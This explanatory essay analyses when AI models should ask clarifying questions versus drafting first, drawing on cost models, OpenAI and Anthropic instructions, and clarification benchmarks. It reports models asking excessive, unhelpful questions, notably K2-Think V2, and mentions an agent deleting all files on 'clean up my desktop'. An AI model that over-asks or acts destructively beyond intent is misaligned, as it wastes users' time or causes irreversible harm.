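In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) had less success with an adaptation of the method in simulated customer service. The adaptation didn't reduce the burden on users, and it lowered the average task score from 49.4 to 47.4 out of 100. One possible reason is that it scored a question by how much it would reveal about the user's needs rather than by how much it would improve the result.

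### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an early program that made this kind of choice inside Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something, based on what it had learned from about 1,000 example messages. It could then do nothing, ask whether the user wanted help, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

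The values in this table are invented, but they follow the pattern Horvitz describes.

| Action | Value if the user wants an appointment | Value if the user doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the appointment | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 |

If the user wants an appointment with probability p, filling one in has an expected value of p, asking has a value of 0.8, and doing nothing has an expected value of 1 − 0.8p. LookOut should therefore do nothing when p is below 25%, ask when it is between 25% and 80%, and fill in the appointment when it is above 80%.

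These thresholds depend on the circumstances. If the user is busy and the value of a question falls to 0.6, asking is best only between 50% and 60%. If it falls to 0.5, asking is never best. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when someone is concentrating on another task, and less harm on a large screen, where a new window is less likely to cover their work.

A chatbot can't sensibly do nothing, because the user has already asked for something. But it can use another of LookOut's methods, which Horvitz calls "doing less". When LookOut couldn't identify a day and time, it showed the user the most relevant week. Even its wrong guesses were usually near the right place in the calendar, so the user could correct them quickly.

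### Asking before or after showing results

Azzopardi, Aliannejadi and Kanoulas (2022), in *Towards Building Economic Models of Conversational Search*, compare two times at which a search system could ask. In Feedback First, it asks questions and then shows results. In Feedback After, it shows some results, asks a question, and shows more. Suppose a user types Q queries, answers F questions per query, and reads A results at a time. The costs are:

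$$\text{Feedback First} = Q\,(C_q + F C_f + A C_a)$$

$$\text{Feedback After} = Q\,(C_q + F C_f + (1+F)\,A C_a)$$

$C_q$ is the cost of typing a query, $C_f$ is the cost of answering a question, and $C_a$ is the cost of assessing a result. Feedback After has a higher cost because the user assesses one batch of results before the first question and another after every answer.

Aliannejadi, Kanoulas and colleagues (2021), in *Analysing Mixed Initiatives and Search Strategies during Conversational Search*, timed 81 crowdworkers and found that typing a query took 29.3 seconds on average, giving feedback 8.3 and judging the summary of a search result 6.3. If a user types one query, answers one question and judges five summaries at a time, asking before showing any results would take about 69 seconds. Asking afterwards would take about 101, because the user judges a second set of five. The extra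 32 seconds aren't wasted if the first five results were useful.

Azzopardi and colleagues' model predicts that a system should ask more when queries take a lot of effort to type, and less when questions take a lot of effort to answer. It also predicts that one question is enough if it improves the query a lot, and that the system shouldn't ask any if questions hardly improve it. These predictions are sensible, but the model describes average sessions, and Azzopardi and colleagues hadn't measured how much questions help.

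The Feedback First model also can't handle a single request. It calculates the user's gain as

$$\text{gain} = Q^{\,\alpha + \gamma F} A^{\beta}$$

where α, β and γ describe how effective queries, reading and questions are. With only one query, Q is 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1. Questions would then add to the cost and never to the gain, so the model says nothing useful about someone who wants one birthday speech.

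Aliannejadi and colleagues used their timings to simulate more than 12 million searches. The simulated system either asked clarifying questions or suggested extra search terms, before or after showing results. The table gives the average time, in seconds, needed to find a given number of relevant results with each method's best settings.

| Relevant results found | No feedback | Questions first | Questions after | Suggestions first | Suggestions after |
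|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 89 | 123 | 90 | 80 |
| 5 | 338 | 209 | 409 | 278 | 256 |
| 9 | 791 | 407 | 842 | 635 | 541 |

Asking questions first saved only seven seconds when the user needed one result, but more than six minutes when they needed nine, because one improved query led to several results. An assistant likewise has more reason to ask when a lot of later work depends on the answer. Questions lost most of their advantage when typing a new query took less effort, so a user who can easily try again has less need of them.

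### The choice in minutes

A simple model can apply this reasoning to drafts. It measures everything in minutes of the user's time and ignores the few seconds the assistant needs to write.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the assistant's best guess is right | 0.7 |
| q | Cost of a question | 1 minute |
| r | Time to read a draft | 2 minutes |
| k | Time to write a correction | 0.5 minutes |
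| d | Chance that the user notices a wrong draft | 1 |
| L | Loss if the user doesn't notice | 30 minutes |

Suppose for now that the user can answer the question and that the answer leads to a correct draft. Asking then costs the question plus one reading:

$$\text{ask} = q + r$$

Drafting costs one reading, plus whatever a wrong guess leads to. If the user notices the mistake, they write a correction and read a second draft. If they don't, they suffer the loss:

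$$\text{draft} = r + (1-p)\,[\,d(k+r) + (1-d)L\,]$$

The user reads at least one draft either way, so the assistant should draft when the second term is smaller than q. That term is also the value of information, because it is the loss that a correct answer would prevent.

With the example values, a wrong draft adds 2.5 minutes. Drafting takes 2 + 0.3 × 2.5 = 2.75 minutes on average, compared with 3 for asking. The two take the same time when p is 0.6. If users notice every mistake, the assistant should write a draft even when it expects to be wrong almost 40% of the time.

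The result depends heavily on the kind of question. If the user could answer in 8.3 seconds, as the crowdworkers did, the assistant would need to be about 94% sure before drafting. If the user would need four minutes to answer a list of six questions, the assistant should draft however unsure it is, since a wrong draft wastes only 2.5 minutes. The time spent typing an answer is also only part of q. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) separately counts the interruption, the time the person spends answering, and the delay while the task is unfinished.

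*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that makes a similar comparison. It uses a language model to estimate the value of asking and the value of acting now and perhaps being corrected. In a test on ambiguous factual questions, the assistant asked less when simulated users could correct its answers, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell. The other methods tested asked more. In simulated household tasks, it satisfied about as many of the user's preferences as an assistant that always asked, with one-eleventh as many questions.

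### Mistakes the user doesn't notice

If one wrong draft in ten goes unnoticed, the average time lost to a wrong draft rises from 2.5 minutes to 0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 30 = 5.25 minutes. With p at 0.7, drafting takes 3.575 minutes and asking still takes 3, so the assistant should ask.

A loss of 30 minutes means the user would give up half an hour to avoid the consequences. That seems low for a joke that upsets a guest at a birthday party, and far too low for many irreversible actions. The table shows how sure the assistant needs to be before drafting has a smaller expected loss than asking a one-minute question.

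| Chance that the user notices | Loss of 10 minutes | Loss of 30 minutes | Loss of 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 69% | 81% | 93% |
| 60% | 82% | 93% | 98% |

The bottom row may be the most realistic. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people who got a recommendation without being asked any questions accepted 39% of the faulty ones unchanged, so they acted on at most 61% of the mistakes. They named the actual mistake only 38% of the time. But to find those mistakes, people had to check the recommendation against a list of requirements, and a user will probably notice the wrong tone in a speech more easily.

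Questions may make other mistakes harder to catch. People who answered questions first named the planted mistake 30% of the time, 8 percentage points less often than people who didn't, though that difference could be chance. If one draft in ten has a mistake unrelated to the question, and that mistake takes 30 minutes of the user's time if missed and 2.5 if caught, the lower detection rate adds an average of 0.1 × 0.08 × 27.5 = 0.22 minutes. A one-minute question would then take about 1.2 minutes in total.

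### When the user can't answer

Let a be the chance that the user can answer. If they can't, the assistant has to fall back on its best guess, which is as likely to be right as before. If the user notices every mistake, asking now costs:

$$\text{ask} = q + r + (1-a)(1-p)(k+r)$$

At p = 0.5, drafting takes 3.25 minutes on average. Asking takes 3 minutes if the user can certainly answer, but drafting is faster once a, the chance that they can answer, falls below 0.8. If the user hasn't decided what tone they want, a may be close to zero, and an open question about it would waste a minute and leave the assistant with the same guess.

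The user may also give a wrong answer, which the assistant will follow. Suppose the user always answers, but is right only with probability a, and every wrong answer leads to a wrong draft. The cost of asking becomes:

$$\text{ask} = q + r + (1-a)(k+r)$$

Drafting now takes less time than asking if a, the probability that the user's answer is right, is below 0.9. In the product-search experiment by Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, people gave wrong answers 12% of the time in one group and 17% in the other. At those rates, asking would take 3.3 or 3.4 minutes, slightly longer than drafting.

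### Two short drafts

If a request has two plausible interpretations, the assistant can show a short draft of each. Suppose the interpretations are equally likely and each draft takes half a minute to read. Suppose also that a user shown only a wrong draft would fail to notice the mistake one time in ten, and would then lose 30 minutes. Showing a single draft therefore loses the user an average of 1.5 minutes through unnoticed mistakes, while a second draft adds half a minute of reading.

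| Reply | Cost in minutes |
|---|---|
| One draft | 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30) = 2.45 |
| A question, then a draft | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
| Two drafts | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, plus the effort of choosing |

Offering two drafts is better than asking if choosing takes less than half a minute and comparing the drafts always reveals the wrong one. The second condition is demanding. If users picked the wrong draft without noticing just 2% of the time, the average loss would be 0.6 minutes, and asking would be better even if choosing took no time. Two complete speeches would also take too long, since reading both would take four minutes, compared with three for a question and one speech.

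*On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) proves that, under fairly general conditions, the set of options most likely to contain something the user values highly is also the set whose comparison most improves the next recommendation. Under those conditions, an assistant can use the same set of drafts to please the user and to learn what the user wants. For example, a solemn speech that the user will almost certainly reject is a poor offer, and the assistant learns little from the rejection. The proof covers only the next choice and assumes that the user already has preferences to discover, though Viappiani and Boutilier acknowledge that people often construct them while choosing.

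### One stated assumption

A stated assumption can be cheaper still. Suppose the assistant puts "I've assumed you are the one speaking" above a two-minute speech, and the line takes six seconds (0.1 minutes) to read. A user who sees that the assumption is wrong can correct it without reading the speech. The cost is then:

$$\text{stated assumption} = 0.1 + r + (1-p)k$$

At p = 0.7, this takes 2.25 minutes on average, compared with 3 for asking. Even if the assumption were always wrong, it would take 2.6 minutes, which is still faster than asking, because the user spends only half a minute on the correction and no time on the bad draft.

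This assumes that everyone reads the line first. People who skip it are no better off than if the assistant had guessed silently. If one wrong draft in ten would otherwise go unnoticed and waste 30 minutes, about half of users need to read the line for it to work better than asking a question. Researchers could measure that proportion quite easily.

### Several gaps at once

Most requests leave out more than one detail, and the chance of guessing them all correctly falls quickly as the number of details grows. If the assistant guesses six independent details and each guess is 90% likely to be right, the chance that all six are right is only 53%. Showing every combination isn't practical, because six details with two possibilities each would require 64 drafts.

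Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026), in *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*, study this problem for shopping, where a customer can describe what they want in more detail or look through more products. If the assistant picks products at random according to its estimate of the customer's taste, it is often best for the customer to explain some of what they want and then browse several options. For products with 15 features, they calculate that about 15 options would be best under plausible assumptions about the effort of explaining and browsing. If the assistant can instead give extra weight to what the customer said, it is best for the customer to only explain or only browse, whichever takes less effort.

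Their model underestimates the effort of reading through many drafts. It treats the effort of looking through options as proportional to the logarithm of their number, so 16 options take only four times as much effort as two. That may be reasonable for photographs of headphones, but reading 16 speeches takes eight times as long as reading two.

### Irritating questions

The cost model assigns the same cost to a pointless question as to a useful one of equal length. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators compare pairs of simulated conversations with equal numbers of questions. The annotators tended to find a conversation more tiring when its questions were less useful. A score for the questions' value, based on things like whether the user had already given the answer, matched 73.6% of their judgements, while the number of words in the questions matched 56.7%, not much better than chance.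 The annotators read the conversations but didn't take part in them. Still, the result suggests that q should be higher for a question the assistant could have answered itself.

Each extra question also helps less than the one before. Zhang and colleagues found that a limit of one question kept 49% of the improvement in task scores from unlimited questions. A limit of two kept 71%, and a limit of three kept 80%.

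### Remembering the answer

Zhang and colleagues reduced the burden on users by a further 13% within a conversation by checking each proposed question against a record of earlier answers. An answer can also be useful in later conversations. For example, an answer about how long the user likes their emails might save many questions over a year.

An assistant that remembers corrections can learn what the user wants from a wrong draft, just as it can by asking. Asking has the clearest advantage when the user doesn't notice the draft's mistake, because the assistant may then treat the accepted draft as confirmation and make the same wrong guess every time.

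### Wrong probabilities

Every calculation so far assumes the assistant knows p. An assistant is well calibrated if its guesses are right 80% of the time when it says it is 80% sure. Dong, Hu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were reasonably well calibrated when guessing animals but less so when diagnosing illnesses.

Overconfidence loses more time than underconfidence in the example where one wrong draft in ten goes unnoticed. If the assistant thinks it is 90% sure but is right only 60% of the time, it will write a draft, which loses 4.1 minutes on average, when asking would have lost 3. If it makes the opposite mistake, it will ask, which loses 3 minutes, when drafting would have lost about 2.5. An assistant that doesn't know how reliable its confidence is should therefore lean towards asking when mistakes are easy to miss.

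Drafts that change what people want are harder to account for in the cost model. It defines a draft as right if it matches the user's preference, but reading the draft may have changed that preference. A daughter who reads a pleasant draft and then drops the story of her father's all-night drive would report no mistake, and she might not spend even a minute to get the old idea back.

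## What are today's assistants told to do, and what do they do?

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish instructions on when their assistants should ask the user a question. In 2024 OpenAI wanted its models to ask when a request was very unclear, but both companies now prefer that their assistants attempt the task in most cases. In tests, models can spot many ambiguous requests, but how often they ask about them depends heavily on how the researchers set up the conversation.

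### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI publishes a document, the *Model Spec*, that describes how its models should behave. In the first draft (2024), the rule was to ask clarifying questions "rather than guessing" when a request was "markedly unclear". OpenAI intended the draft as a guide for the researchers and labellers who create its training data, so the rule could have affected which replies the models learned to give.

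The rule applied only when the assistant was talking to a person. If a developer's program would use the replies directly, the developer could change a setting so that the assistant answered without asking, even if the request was somewhat ambiguous. A program that needs a list of addresses, for example, can't use a reply that asks which addresses to include.

The February 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid this, the assistant should work out which actions depend on its assumptions about the user's goals, and ask questions "as appropriate". The 2024 rule depended on how unclear the request was, and this one also depends on what a wrong guess would do, which brings it closer to the value of information.

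By October 2025, the default was to attempt the task. OpenAI (2025) wrote that the assistant "typically should take a stab at fulfilling the request". If the user's intent is unclear, the assistant should give "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can", and state its assumptions or ask questions where appropriate. It should assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and avoid trivial questions. It should also prefer something the user can use immediately, such as a complete email, to a partial version. For the birthday speech, that favours a finished 400-word speech over an outline, even though an outline may be a better way to find out what the user wants.

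Three of OpenAI's examples show when an assistant should ask and when it should guess. If a user asks for a Valentine card, the assistant should ask a question first. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, it should guess which Rochester they mean and state the assumption. If a user asks for the Giants' roster, it should ask which team they mean, unless the context makes that clear.

"Rochester" and "the Giants" are both ambiguous, but only "the Giants" merits a question. A plausible reason is that the Rochester in New York is much better known for its colleges than the one in Minnesota, so a guess is likely to be right. The San Francisco Giants (baseball) and the New York Giants (American football) are both famous, so a guess between them is closer to 50/50.

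The Valentine card is more like the birthday speech, because both depend on private facts about the person they are for. The assistant should ask before writing the speech if it follows the card example, but should write it without asking if it follows the preference for usable work. A draft with gaps in square brackets is a compromise, though the speaker has to fill them in before reading it out.

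A "robust answer" is one that works whichever way the user meant the question. For example, someone who asks whether the tooth fairy is real might be a curious adult or a parent with a child listening. OpenAI approves of replying that some people believe in the tooth fairy and some don't, and that what matters is the special feeling of finding a surprise in the morning. A robust speech is much harder to write, because one that would suit any father is unlikely to be very good for a particular father.

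OpenAI still approves of asking first in some of its other examples. In one, a user wearing traditional clothes on a video call asks for dinner recipes. The assistant should ask which cuisines or ingredients they like rather than infer this from their clothes. In another, a user asks aloud what to consider when planning a 30th birthday party. Since a long list is tedious to listen to, though easy to skim on a screen, the assistant should mention a few topics, such as the venue and the guest list, and ask whether the user wants a detailed list or to start with something specific.

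Another example combines a plan with a question. A user asks the assistant to book a business trip to London. The assistant writes out its plan, including a preference for non-stop flights and a budget of $4,000 that the user never mentioned, and asks for corrections before booking anything. Inventing a budget is fine here because the user sees it before the assistant spends any money.

### The October 2026 revision

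OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the document now has five underlying values, including faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice. According to Mowshowitz, a model should cover all the likely meanings of an ambiguous question if it can, and ask for clarification as needed. It should also check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection. The revision therefore seems to keep the preference for attempting an answer, with questions as a backup.

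The new version covers context in more detail. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new subsection on how earlier conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want. OpenAI also removed most of its detailed style rules. According to KIberblick's German article *OpenAI's Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the models' style should now depend more on users' preferences. A model that remembers a user's dislike of sentimental speeches has one less question to ask before drafting a toast, but what the user wanted in a toast for a colleague is weak evidence of what they want to say to their father.

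### Claude's instructions

Anthropic instructs Claude partly through a system prompt, text that the company adds to the start of every conversation. Anthropic's *System Prompts* contains the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps, which Anthropic updates periodically. These prompts don't apply to programs that other developers build on Claude. The prompt of 16 April 2026, for Claude Opus 4.7, has a section on acting and clarifying that favours attempts more strongly than OpenAI's document does.

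Anthropic tells Claude that when a request leaves out minor details, people typically want "a reasonable attempt now, not to be interviewed first". It tells Claude to ask before starting only if the request is "genuinely unanswerable without the missing information", such as when the user refers to an attachment that isn't there.

This rule doesn't account for details that are important but not essential. Claude can always write some kind of speech for a 70-year-old father, so the request is never unanswerable. A story that only the family knows is hardly a minor detail, but under the rule Claude wouldn't be justified in asking for it before drafting, though it could still ask afterward. Elsewhere in the prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to do its best with an ambiguous request before asking for clarification, and to avoid asking more than one question per reply.

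Claude should also try its tools before asking the user. It might find the answer by searching the web, looking up the user's location or checking their calendar. For the speech, a calendar entry could show that the party is at a restaurant, and an old conversation could contain the father's name. This saves the user time when a fact has been recorded, but the father's all-night drive probably hasn't been.

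If a user asks Claude to send a message or add something to a to-do list, Anthropic wants Claude to look for a tool that can do it, and offer a draft to copy only if there isn't one. When someone requests content directed at a child, Claude must not assume unstated details that make the request seem safer than it is. A wrong guess there could do far more harm than writing a speech in the wrong tone.

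Some people like to be asked first, including some of the clients commissioning art in *MAIA*. Claude's users can save preferences about things like tone and formatting, so someone who wants to be asked questions before a long piece of writing could try saving that as a preference too.

Developers can add their own instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* includes a sample prompt for designing web pages that tells the model to add no extra features and to "choose the simplest valid interpretation" of anything ambiguous. The simplest interpretation isn't always the most likely one. Someone who asks for a contact page may well want a form, but the simplest valid page just gives an email address. Still, a missing form is easier for the user to notice than the unwanted features an elaborate page may contain.

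### Noticing ambiguity and asking about it

Instructions are a poor guide to what assistants do. OpenAI warns that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie tested whether models that recognise an ambiguous question also ask a clarifying question. They used 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which human annotators had judged ambiguous. A question like "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because it has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. In one condition, ten models simply answered the questions. In another, they had to say whether each question was ambiguous. Another model, GPT-5 nano, checked whether the answers included a clarifying question.

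The table shows five of the ten models, without any search results to help them.

| Model | Ambiguous questions it called ambiguous | Clear questions it called ambiguous | Ambiguous questions it asked about | Clear questions it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
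| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 68% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

GPT-4.1 labelled three quarters of the 575 ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but asked for clarification on only two. Su and Cardie conclude that models can recognise ambiguity but don't point it out unless asked. They suspect that training rewards direct answers more than admissions of doubt.

"Knowing" overstates it, though, because GPT-4.1 also called half of the clear questions ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B called just over two thirds of each kind ambiguous, so it could hardly tell them apart. If GPT-4.1 had asked a question whenever it saw an ambiguity, it would have asked about 434 ambiguous questions and 220 clear ones, so a third of its questions would have been pointless. Training a model to ask when it judges a question ambiguous would help much more if those judgments were accurate.

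The two Claude models asked the most on ambiguous questions, but in different ways. Sonnet asked about 13 ambiguous questions and one clear one, so it seems to have been selective. Haiku asked slightly more often about the clear questions than the ambiguous ones. (The paper mostly calls these models Claude 3.5, but one of its tables lists Claude 4.5 versions.)

These small differences deserve little weight, because GPT-5 nano's labels are inconsistent. By its labels, GPT-4.1 answered 99.5% of the ambiguous questions, refused none and asked for clarification on 0.3%. Nearly all of those replies should have counted as plain answers, but GPT-5 nano put only 91.7% in that category, a gap larger than any model's rate of asking.

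Models may also ask more often than the experiment found, since Su and Cardie had them answer the questions directly. Their categories don't distinguish a silent guess from a stated assumption. A reply that began "Assuming you mean the 1982 film" would have counted as a plain answer, although OpenAI recommends this approach for the colleges in Rochester. The figures may therefore understate how well some models handled ambiguity.

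### When search results hide the question

Su and Cardie repeated the test with relevant Wikipedia passages. The models gave more accurate answers, but most of those that had asked clarifying questions in the first test asked fewer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate on ambiguous questions fell from 2.3% to 0.3%, and Haiku's from 4.9% to 2.4%. The passages also made some models worse at spotting ambiguity. GPT-4o recognised 80% of the ambiguous questions without the passages and 62% with them.

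This is a risk for Anthropic's rule that Claude should use its tools before asking. A search for "Who played Annie?" may return a good page about the 1982 film, and the model may then stop considering the other films. A search can find a fact that the user would otherwise have to look up, but only the user knows which film they meant. So the model should consider what else the request could mean both before and after it searches.

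Compared with people, models also more often explained an ambiguity by saying that two people or things shared a name, and less often identified that a question could be answered at different levels of detail. For example, "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" could call for a list of continents, a front or a particular battle. Requests for writing often leave the level of detail unclear too. A user who asks for a speech to include "something about Dad's career" might want a sentence or half the speech.

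OpenAI's alternative, covering every likely meaning, also makes answers less accurate. The ambiguous questions averaged 4.3 meanings each. Su and Cardie rewrote each meaning as a separate, clear question and found that GPT-4.1 answered every version correctly for only 21% of the original questions, or 25% when it had the Wikipedia passages. An answer that covers all the meanings will usually include the one the user wanted, but it will often contain a mistake about one of the others.

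### The price of another question

In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) scored whole conversations. Only counting clarifying questions would have treated useful and pointless ones alike. Each conversation began with an ambiguous request, and software picked one of its possible meanings as what the user wanted. The model being tested could ask up to five questions in its own words before answering, and GPT-5 nano played the user.

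The score for a conversation is:

$$R = U - C - P$$

U is 1 if the model finds the right meaning and 0 if it doesn't. C is a deduction for every token the model writes. P is the total of the penalties, such as those for questions that don't help separate the possible meanings or that come after the meaning is clear.

| Model | Found the right meaning | Average questioning turns | Cost of writing (C) | Penalties (P) | Score (R) |
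|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 1.4 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 1.2 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.66 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 2.1 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74% | 4.1 | 4.58 | 0.48 | −4.24 |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout found the right meaning about equally often, but Llama took almost one more turn per conversation and scored a third lower than GPT-4.1 because of extra writing and penalties. This is the clearest example of a model that often succeeds but scores badly because it asks too much.

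K2-Think V2 is a more extreme but less clear case, and its published figures don't quite add up. It found the right meaning 74% of the time but still scored far below zero, mostly because it wrote so much. If it had written as little per turn as Llama, its cost would have been about 0.42 instead of 4.58. Even then it would have scored about −0.15, because it asked so many unhelpful or unnecessary questions.

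Ta and colleagues penalize what the assistant writes but not what the user has to write in reply. Like other length-based measures, theirs penalizes a short open question less than a list of three possible tones, although the user could answer the list with one word.

### What regret measures

Regret is the difference between the model's score and the score of a reference planner, a program that chooses among the useful questions for each request. Ta and colleagues also divide the regret by how much the planner gains over the best immediate answer:

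$$\text{normalised regret} = \frac{R_{\text{planner}} - R_{\text{model}}}{R_{\text{planner}} - R_{\text{immediate answer}}}$$

Suppose the planner scores 0.9 on a request, an immediate answer scores 0.3 and the model scores 0.6. The model's regret is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Its normalised regret is 0.3 ÷ (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.5, so it got half of the available benefit of asking. A normalised regret of 0 means the model matched the planner, 1 means it did no better than answering at once, and anything above 1 means it did worse.

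Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest normalised regret in the main test, 0.56, so by this measure even the best model missed more than half of the benefit. But the planner is an extremely demanding standard, which a model that has to write its questions in sentences can't meet. Adding the models' regret to their scores shows that the planner scored almost exactly 1 in nearly every comparison, which means it was nearly always right with almost no penalty.

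The requests also made guessing unusually hard. Ta and colleagues had removed those where one meaning was much more likely than the rest, and every meaning of the remaining requests was equally likely to be the right one. K2-V2, a model that almost never asked anything, found the right meaning only 39% of the time. An assistant that guesses New York for Rochester would probably do much better. The test is good for comparing how models ask questions, but it overstates how often they need to ask them.

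Both this test and Su and Cardie's included GPT-4.1. It asked for clarification on about 0.3% of ambiguous questions in Su and Cardie's test, and took an average of 1.2 questioning turns per request in this one. The requests were different, but the set-up more likely explains the gap, since Su and Cardie wanted direct answers and Ta and colleagues gave the models a conversation with room for questions. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* similarly found that GPT-5.4 answered directly when it had no instructions about ambiguity. It therefore makes little sense to describe how readily a model asks questions without saying what instructions it had.

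### Vague users and shoppers

Ta and colleagues also tried simulated users who were vague or contradicted themselves. Qwen 3.5 Flash asked questions in about one turn with a cooperative user and in 2.3 with a contradictory one, and its success rate fell from 71% to 67%. Llama 4 Maverick went from 1.6 such turns to 2.5, and its success rate hardly changed, so the extra questions made up for poor answers only with Llama.

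In a separate test, the models helped a simulated shopper find a product. This is closer to a request that depends on taste, and the models did much worse. Llama 4 Maverick had the best normalised regret, at 0.99, followed by Qwen 3.5 Flash at 1.07 and Grok 4.1 Fast at 2.01. A score of 1 is as good as answering immediately, so even Llama gained almost nothing from its questions once Ta and colleagues had subtracted the penalty for asking them, and Grok would have done better to recommend a product straight away.

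### Models that hold on to their first draft

Drafting first works only if the assistant can change course when the user corrects it. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Philippe Laban and colleagues found that models were surprisingly bad at this. They split the instructions for tasks such as writing a program or solving a maths problem into pieces, and a simulated user revealed one piece at a time. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance was 39% lower than when the models got the full instructions at the start.

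The problem was that the models often guessed the missing details, attempted a full solution too early, and then relied on that attempt too much as new information arrived. They had all the information by the end, and they did nearly as well as usual when they got all the pieces in one message, so neither the missing information itself nor the way the instructions were split explains the problem.

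Models scored about 31 out of 100 on average when their first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation, and about 64 when it came in the last fifth. One would expect this if an early attempt gets in the way of a later one. But it doesn't prove that waiting caused the better results, because some tasks may have made it more obvious that information was missing.

Suppose an assistant writes the speech about the father teaching his children to ride a bicycle, and the user replies that their mother did that. The assistant may replace the bicycle with a swimming lesson but keep the theme of patient teaching, the joke about wobbling through life and the closing line that refers back to it. It has corrected the fact, but the speech is still built around a memory it made up. If the user has become attached to the draft by then, neither of them is likely to suggest starting again.

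The cost model in minutes assumed that one correction was enough. Suppose instead that each correction works with probability s, and that the user keeps trying until the draft is right. They then need an average of 1/s corrections. With the earlier example values and a 70% chance that the first guess is right, the cost of drafting becomes:

$$\text{draft} = 2 + 0.3 \times \frac{2.5}{s}$$

Asking first still takes 3 minutes if the model uses the answer properly. Drafting is faster only if corrections work more than 75% of the time. If they work 60% of the time, drafting takes 3.25 minutes, so asking is faster even though the user notices every mistake.

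We can't infer s for a real draft from Laban's experiment, because the simulated user kept revealing the next part of the instructions instead of pointing out what was wrong with the model's attempt. A correction like "Mum taught us to ride, so take that story out" is much easier to act on than a new requirement with no explanation of how it affects the draft. The experiment also used models from early 2025 or earlier, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the drop may be a different size today.

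After a major correction, the assistant can fix this problem by writing a new speech from everything the user has said so far, instead of editing the old one. This takes a model only a few more seconds. The user can do the same by putting all the requirements into one message in a new conversation.

### Speeches don't have an answer key

In all of these tests, the researchers knew the right answer before the conversation started. That makes scoring easy, but it also means the simulated user always has something definite in mind. Ta's simulated shopper, for example, wanted a particular product from the first turn. Real shoppers are often less sure, as Saracay's sweater experiment showed.

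A simulated user with a fixed preference for a tender speech can answer "What tone would you like?", so the question will look useful, but a real user may not know until they see a tender speech next to a funny one. The imagined writer in *DiscoverLLM*, who wanted a unique tone but couldn't say what kind, would better test whether an assistant should ask about taste.

Creative requests also have more acceptable answers than factual ones. Only one answer is right when a user asks who played Annie in the 1982 film, but a daughter might be happy to read out any of a hundred different speeches. An assistant that guesses is therefore more likely to write an acceptable speech than these tests suggest. But she might have much preferred a speech with the all-night drive in it, and a test that gives any acceptable speech full marks wouldn't measure that difference.

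The scoring in *One More Turn, Less Regret* puts drafts at a particular disadvantage, because the model's answer ends the conversation and a wrong answer earns nothing. In practice, someone who gets a list of colleges in the wrong Rochester can usually correct the assistant by typing "I meant Minnesota". Su and Cardie looked at only one reply per question, so they couldn't measure corrections either.

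A fairer test would let the simulated user read a draft, respond to it and get another. The user would know some private facts from the start but settle on a tone only after seeing examples. It would also need to miss some mistakes, as the people in Zheng's experiment did, because a user who caught every detail the assistant invented would make drafting look safer than it is.

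## What changes when the assistant works for a long time or acts on the world?

An agent carries out many steps by itself, using tools such as a code editor or a browser. Its first attempt may take hours, produce more code than the user can check, or be an action such as a payment. This makes drafting first much less attractive, since its main advantage was that a bad draft wastes only a few minutes.

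Most agent work is still brief. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The longest 0.1% of these stretches lasted more than 45 minutes, nearly twice as long as three months earlier. Trying first usually still makes sense for a 45-second change, but it becomes a problem when the job is long or the action can't be undone.

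### Work that can be thrown away and actions that can't

A user can delete a bad program that an agent wrote, but if the agent pays the wrong invoice, the money is gone. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that a chatbot's mistakes are visible and recoverable, while an agent's can permanently change something outside the conversation. The paper overstates how visible a chatbot's mistakes are, since people in Zheng's experiment often missed the mistakes in a recommendation, but a recommendation still has no effect until somebody follows it.

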